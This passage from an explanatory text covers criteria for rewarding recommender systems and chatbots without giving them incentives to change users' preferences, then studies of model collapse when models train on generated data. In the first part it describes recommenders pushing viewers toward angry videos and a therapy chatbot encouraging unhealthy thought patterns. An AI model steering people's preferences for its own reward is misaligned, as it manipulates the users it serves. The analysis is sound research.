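| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits little besides doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
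| Privileged reward | One state that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | May permit only doing nothing |

Current systems already use some of these criteria, although their developers did not choose them as such. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect. In the example of the 20 videos, both criteria favour angry videos. Their total is 159 under real-time reward, which counts each rating when the viewer gives it, and 180 under final reward, where the changed viewer rates all 20 videos at the end.

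Initial reward gives the opposite result, 120 for documentaries and 40 for angry videos, so it protects this viewer. But it protects whatever preferences the developer measures first. If the developer measures them after the viewer has changed, the recommender will keep showing him angry videos, and if he began to lose interest in them, the reward would favor restoring his interest. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. Measuring preferences again at regular intervals doesn't necessarily help, because a person the system has already influenced may confirm the new preferences.

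A system that optimizes initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would urge him to become a poet and then keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

Carroll and colleagues devised two criteria themselves, constrained real-time reward and unambiguous desirability. The second allows influence as long as no version of the person would rather have done without the system. Suppose the viewer would watch ten documentaries and ten angry videos without a recommender. His original self would rate this selection at 80, and his changed self at 120. Replacing an angry video with a documentary raises the original self's rating by 4 points and lowers the changed self's by 6, so any other mix would leave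 one of them worse off. The recommender could still look for better documentaries and better angry videos, but it couldn't alter the balance between them, even if the viewer's taste for angry videos came entirely from an earlier recommender.

Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. This avoids having to decide which preferences are right. But a system without the incentive can still change people by accident, as the sports forecasts do, and the researchers' experiments show how easily a new training method can bring back a hidden incentive.

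All eight criteria use the ratings given by a person's possible selves, and the same ratings can describe very different events. If the angry videos were chess lessons, a viewer who rated the lessons 2 at first would rate them 9 after three of them, and would then find documentaries dull. Every total would stay the same, but few people would call this manipulation. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that changing the story behind their own examples, without changing the model, can make the influence look desirable. The two cases may differ in how the change came about, for instance through practice or through deceit, which the ratings do not record.

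## Models trained on the output of earlier models

Recommenders and chatbots can change later training data by changing the people who produce it. A language model's own text can also enter the data, because people post it online and developers collect web pages to train new models. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a model that labels images. Some users post photos with the model's labels and others write their own, and the next version trains on both. Taori and Hashimoto also report that Google researchers worried that their translation system would train on its own translations, and began to watermark its output.

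In this loop, part of the training data comes from a source that doesn't depend on the model, such as text that people wrote themselves, and the rest is sampled from the deployed model. The distribution map therefore has a known form, and nobody has to change their behaviour in response to a prediction. This lets researchers run the loop on real language and image models without assuming how people would react.

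If the deployed model generated the whole training set, and the set were unlimited, every model would be performatively stable under the usual training loss, because no other model could fit its output better. No one could detect the model's errors from the data. Real training sets are limited, which makes the problem worse.

### How rare cases disappear

Suppose 90% of people's greetings are "hello" and ten rarer greetings make up 1% each. A model learns these frequencies exactly and generates 100 greetings. The next model learns the frequencies in that sample and generates another 100, and so on.

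Each rare greeting appears once in the first sample on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it again. Other rare greetings appear two or three times, so the expected share of each rare greeting stays at 1%. But a greeting that has become more common can still disappear later. The table shows how many of the ten rare greetings remain on average.

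| Generation | With 100 greetings per generation | With 1,000 greetings per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 8.2 |

Larger samples delay the loss but don't prevent it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that this process always ends with only one case left, and that each case's chance of being that case equals its original share. In this example, there is a 90% chance that the last greeting left is "hello".

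Numerical data lose their spread in a similar way. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* that if each generation fits a normal distribution to samples from the one before, the expected standard deviation shrinks towards zero. For a single variable, it halves in about 25 generations with 10 samples per generation, and in about 275 with 100.

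Shumailov and colleagues consider limited samples the main source of error, but they describe two others. A model may be too simple for the data, or its training procedure may not find the best fit. Either error can cause the model to assign a positive probability to things that never occur in the original data, so its output may become stranger as well as more uniform.

### Ten generations of a small language model

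The paper by Shumailov and colleagues in *Nature* made the term "model collapse" widely known. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

Researchers took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model generate the 64 tokens that would follow each block. The next generation trained on these continuations, then produced its own from the same original blocks. They repeated this through generation 9, counting the model trained on real articles as generation 0.

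In one experiment, each generation of a language model was trained on the previous generation's output, and its perplexity was measured on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When no original data was used after the first generation, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

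The generated passages got worse over the generations. Given a text about medieval church towers, the generation 0 model produced a somewhat confused passage about church architecture, while the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This removes unusual continuations even when the sample is large, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of limited samples. Their claim that collapse is inevitable depends on their mathematical assumption that each generation trains only on data from the latest model. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixes a misprint of this assumption in the original article.

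### Replacing old data or adding to it

Developers who collect text from the web normally keep at least some of their earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared two procedures: replacing the training set with each new model's output, and adding that output to the original data and the output of all earlier models. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories and measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better) on held-out stories from the original collection.

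| Model | First model | Fourth, after replacing | Fourth, after accumulating | Tenth, after replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 | 2.91 |
| The same, generating mostly likely words | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 | not tested |

For the first model in the table, replacing the data raised perplexity from about 6 to 18 over ten generations. Accumulating data prevented this decline in performance in every language model the researchers tested. The later models had larger training sets and trained for more steps, so their slight improvement isn't evidence that generated stories are better than original ones. But size alone doesn't explain the difference between replacing and accumulating data, because the fourth loss was still 2.18 when the researchers replaced the data with an equally large set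 from the latest model only.

Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, where each generation supplies n records with d features and noise of variance σ². Let c = σ²d/(n − d − 1), which is the first model's expected squared error apart from unavoidable noise. After t generations, the error is

- ct if new data replace the old
- c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t) if they replace the old but the set grows by n records each time
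- c(1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t²) if all data accumulate

For t = 10, these are 10c, 2.9c and 1.55c. With accumulation, the tenth batch makes up only a tenth of the data, so its noise shifts the model a tenth as much and adds a hundredth as much squared error. The total therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's error.

In the greeting example, accumulation turns the process into a version of Pólya's urn, the model used earlier for police patrols. The original greetings stay in the collection, so none can disappear, but their shares settle at random values instead of returning to the true ones.

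Accumulation also worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, the error still rose with each generation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses became rarer in the generated faces. They also discuss an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation. That decline seems to have occurred only when each round added twice as much generated data as the existing collection, which reduces the share of original data to a third of its previous value each time.

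### When a model exaggerates what it learned

Averaging over many batches reduces random errors, which partly cancel out, but it helps less if every model errs in the same direction. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a model that can't tell nurses from doctors in photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of whom are nurses. Labeling all of them "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while assigning the two labels at random in the learned proportions is right only 56% of the time. But the random labels preserve the true proportions on average, whereas labeling everyone "nurse" adds a false pattern to the next training set.

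They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output is close to the bias in its training data, whatever the labels in those data are. Bias here means any chosen statistic, such as the share of nurses. Suppose that each model's output differs from its training data by at most δ, and that each round adds m records labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. In the long run, a share of at most k/(m + k) of the data carries the previous model's bias. If a is the largest bias that can build up, then a = δ + a × k/(m + k), which gives

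a = δ(m + k)/m

The bias is at most 5δ if 80% of new records come from the model, and at most 2δ if half do. If people add no new records, the more detailed bound grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

The bound applies to the average over many possible runs. In the greeting example, δ is zero because the expected share of each greeting never changes, yet in any single run most rare greetings soon disappear. A developer therefore needs a model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data and a way to limit how many rare outputs are lost by chance.

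Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in several settings. In one, half the pictures in an image collection showed dogs, and the model supplied 80% of new labels. The share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, and accuracy improved by 1.6 points because the collection grew. The result was much worse for pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was about 20 points and the bound allowed any result. After 16 rounds, again with 80% of new labels from the model, the share labelled as women had risen to 97%.

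In a language experiment, they trained GPT-2 models to complete sentences and counted quotation marks, which were common in repetitive output. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with random sampling from the more likely words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. This supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the decline that Shumailov and colleagues measured. Training the beam-search model until it had nearly memorised its data reduced the final average to 0.8, since such models tend to reproduce the frequencies in their data. But it also raised the first model's perplexity on new text from 32 to 599, which makes it a poor remedy in practice.

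### How much real data is enough

Bertrand and colleagues study a developer who keeps the original data and adds output from the latest model only. Let r be the number of generated records for each real one. They prove that retraining returns to the best available model from any starting point close enough to it if

r(1 + h) < 1/2

The term h measures how poorly even the best model fits the real data. It is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and that model's output, multiplied by a limit on how fast the curvature of the loss varies between data points, and divided by the curvature at the best model. If the best model fits perfectly, h is zero and the condition allows up to a third of the training data to be generated. Unlike the basic convergence theorem, the result requires the loss to curve upwards only near the best model, so it suits neural networks better. The result assumes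 unlimited data. With finite samples, the guarantee is only that the model stays near the best one.

In experiments, image generators trained only on generated images always broke down. Retraining a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on small photographs of objects and animals remained stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images. On faces, retraining was stable only when there was fewer than one generated image for every two real ones. The developer could reuse the same real images in every round.

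The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Hardt obtains an exact answer for a simpler case. He applies his stable-signal argument, in which part of the outcome doesn't depend on the deployed model, to language models that can represent any set of word probabilities and train on unlimited data. For a given context, let P\* be the probabilities of the next word in human text, and P_t those of the current model. If the current model generates a share g of the next training set, retraining gives

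P_{t+1} = (1 − g)P\* + gP_t

Here (1 − g)P\* is the stable signal and g is the feedback coefficient. Since g can't exceed 1, the feedback can't grow out of control as it could on the video platform, and the developer doesn't need to add a penalty. After t rounds, the error is gᵗ times the first model's error. Suppose the first model gives a greeting a probability of 3% instead of the true 1%. With g = 0.5, the error falls below 0.2 percentage points after 4 rounds, and with g = 0.9, after 22. With g = 1, the error stays at 2 points forever, but the model doesn't collapse, because unlimited samples include every rare case.

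The first model's error eventually disappears even if the share of real data shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which have a finite sum, half of the error remains permanently.

Keeping old generated data makes the correction much slower. If real data make up a share q of each round's additions and the developer discards nothing, the error after t rounds is roughly proportional to t^(−q). If the initial collection is as large as one round's additions, reducing the error to a tenth takes about 127 rounds with q = 0.5, compared with 4 if the developer discards the old data each round. With q = 0.1, it takes more than ten billion rounds, compared with 22. Each round's new human text is a smaller share of the growing collection, and the old generated text still contains the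 first model's mistakes.

Accumulation therefore protects against random loss but slows the correction of old errors. A developer who could identify generated text could discard it and keep the human text. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that anyone can track generated text at scale. If they are right, companies that collected their data before generated text became common have an advantage.

Real data can also bring back cases that the models have lost. If 10 of every 100 greetings in each training set came from a new sample of human speech, a lost greeting would have about a 10% chance of returning in each round. Reusing the same ten human greetings every round could bring back only those ten. Old human text contains no new words or events, so it can keep a model from getting worse but can't keep it up to date.

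### The web and large models

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that the share of web pages containing AI-generated text rose from near zero before 2022 to nearly 25% in August 2026. The estimate is based on a sample of more than 5 million pages and corrects for detection tools' errors. The share was higher among English pages than among pages in other languages, and much lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. It was highest among the pages least central to the web's network of links.

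If a quarter of every training set came from the latest model, the first model's influence would fall below 1% in four rounds under Hardt's formula, and the bias would be at most 1.33δ under Taori and Hashimoto's bound. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a page that contains some generated text may be mostly human-written, developers don't select pages at random, and the share of generated text may keep rising. The calculations also assume that the human text doesn't change, which would be false if people began to write like chatbots.

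Most experiments train a model on its own output, but the web contains the output of many different models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) examines how models interact through this data. Text from other models may supply cases that one model has lost, but it can't correct an error that all of them share.

The experiments described here used far smaller language models and training sets than current commercial ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used 470 million tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A larger set protects everything that appears in it many times. But in a loop without real data, a fact that appears only once on average has a 37% chance of disappearing in the next generation, whatever the size of the set.

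None of these studies measured whether generated web text has made a large deployed model worse. To find out, a developer would have to train two such models that differed only in how much generated text they used. Comparing a company's successive models is not enough, because they also differ in size, training methods and choice of data, and those differences could mask harm from generated text or lower scores on their own. Average scores are also poor at detecting early collapse, since a model that had lost all ten rare greetings would still know the one that people use 90% of the time.
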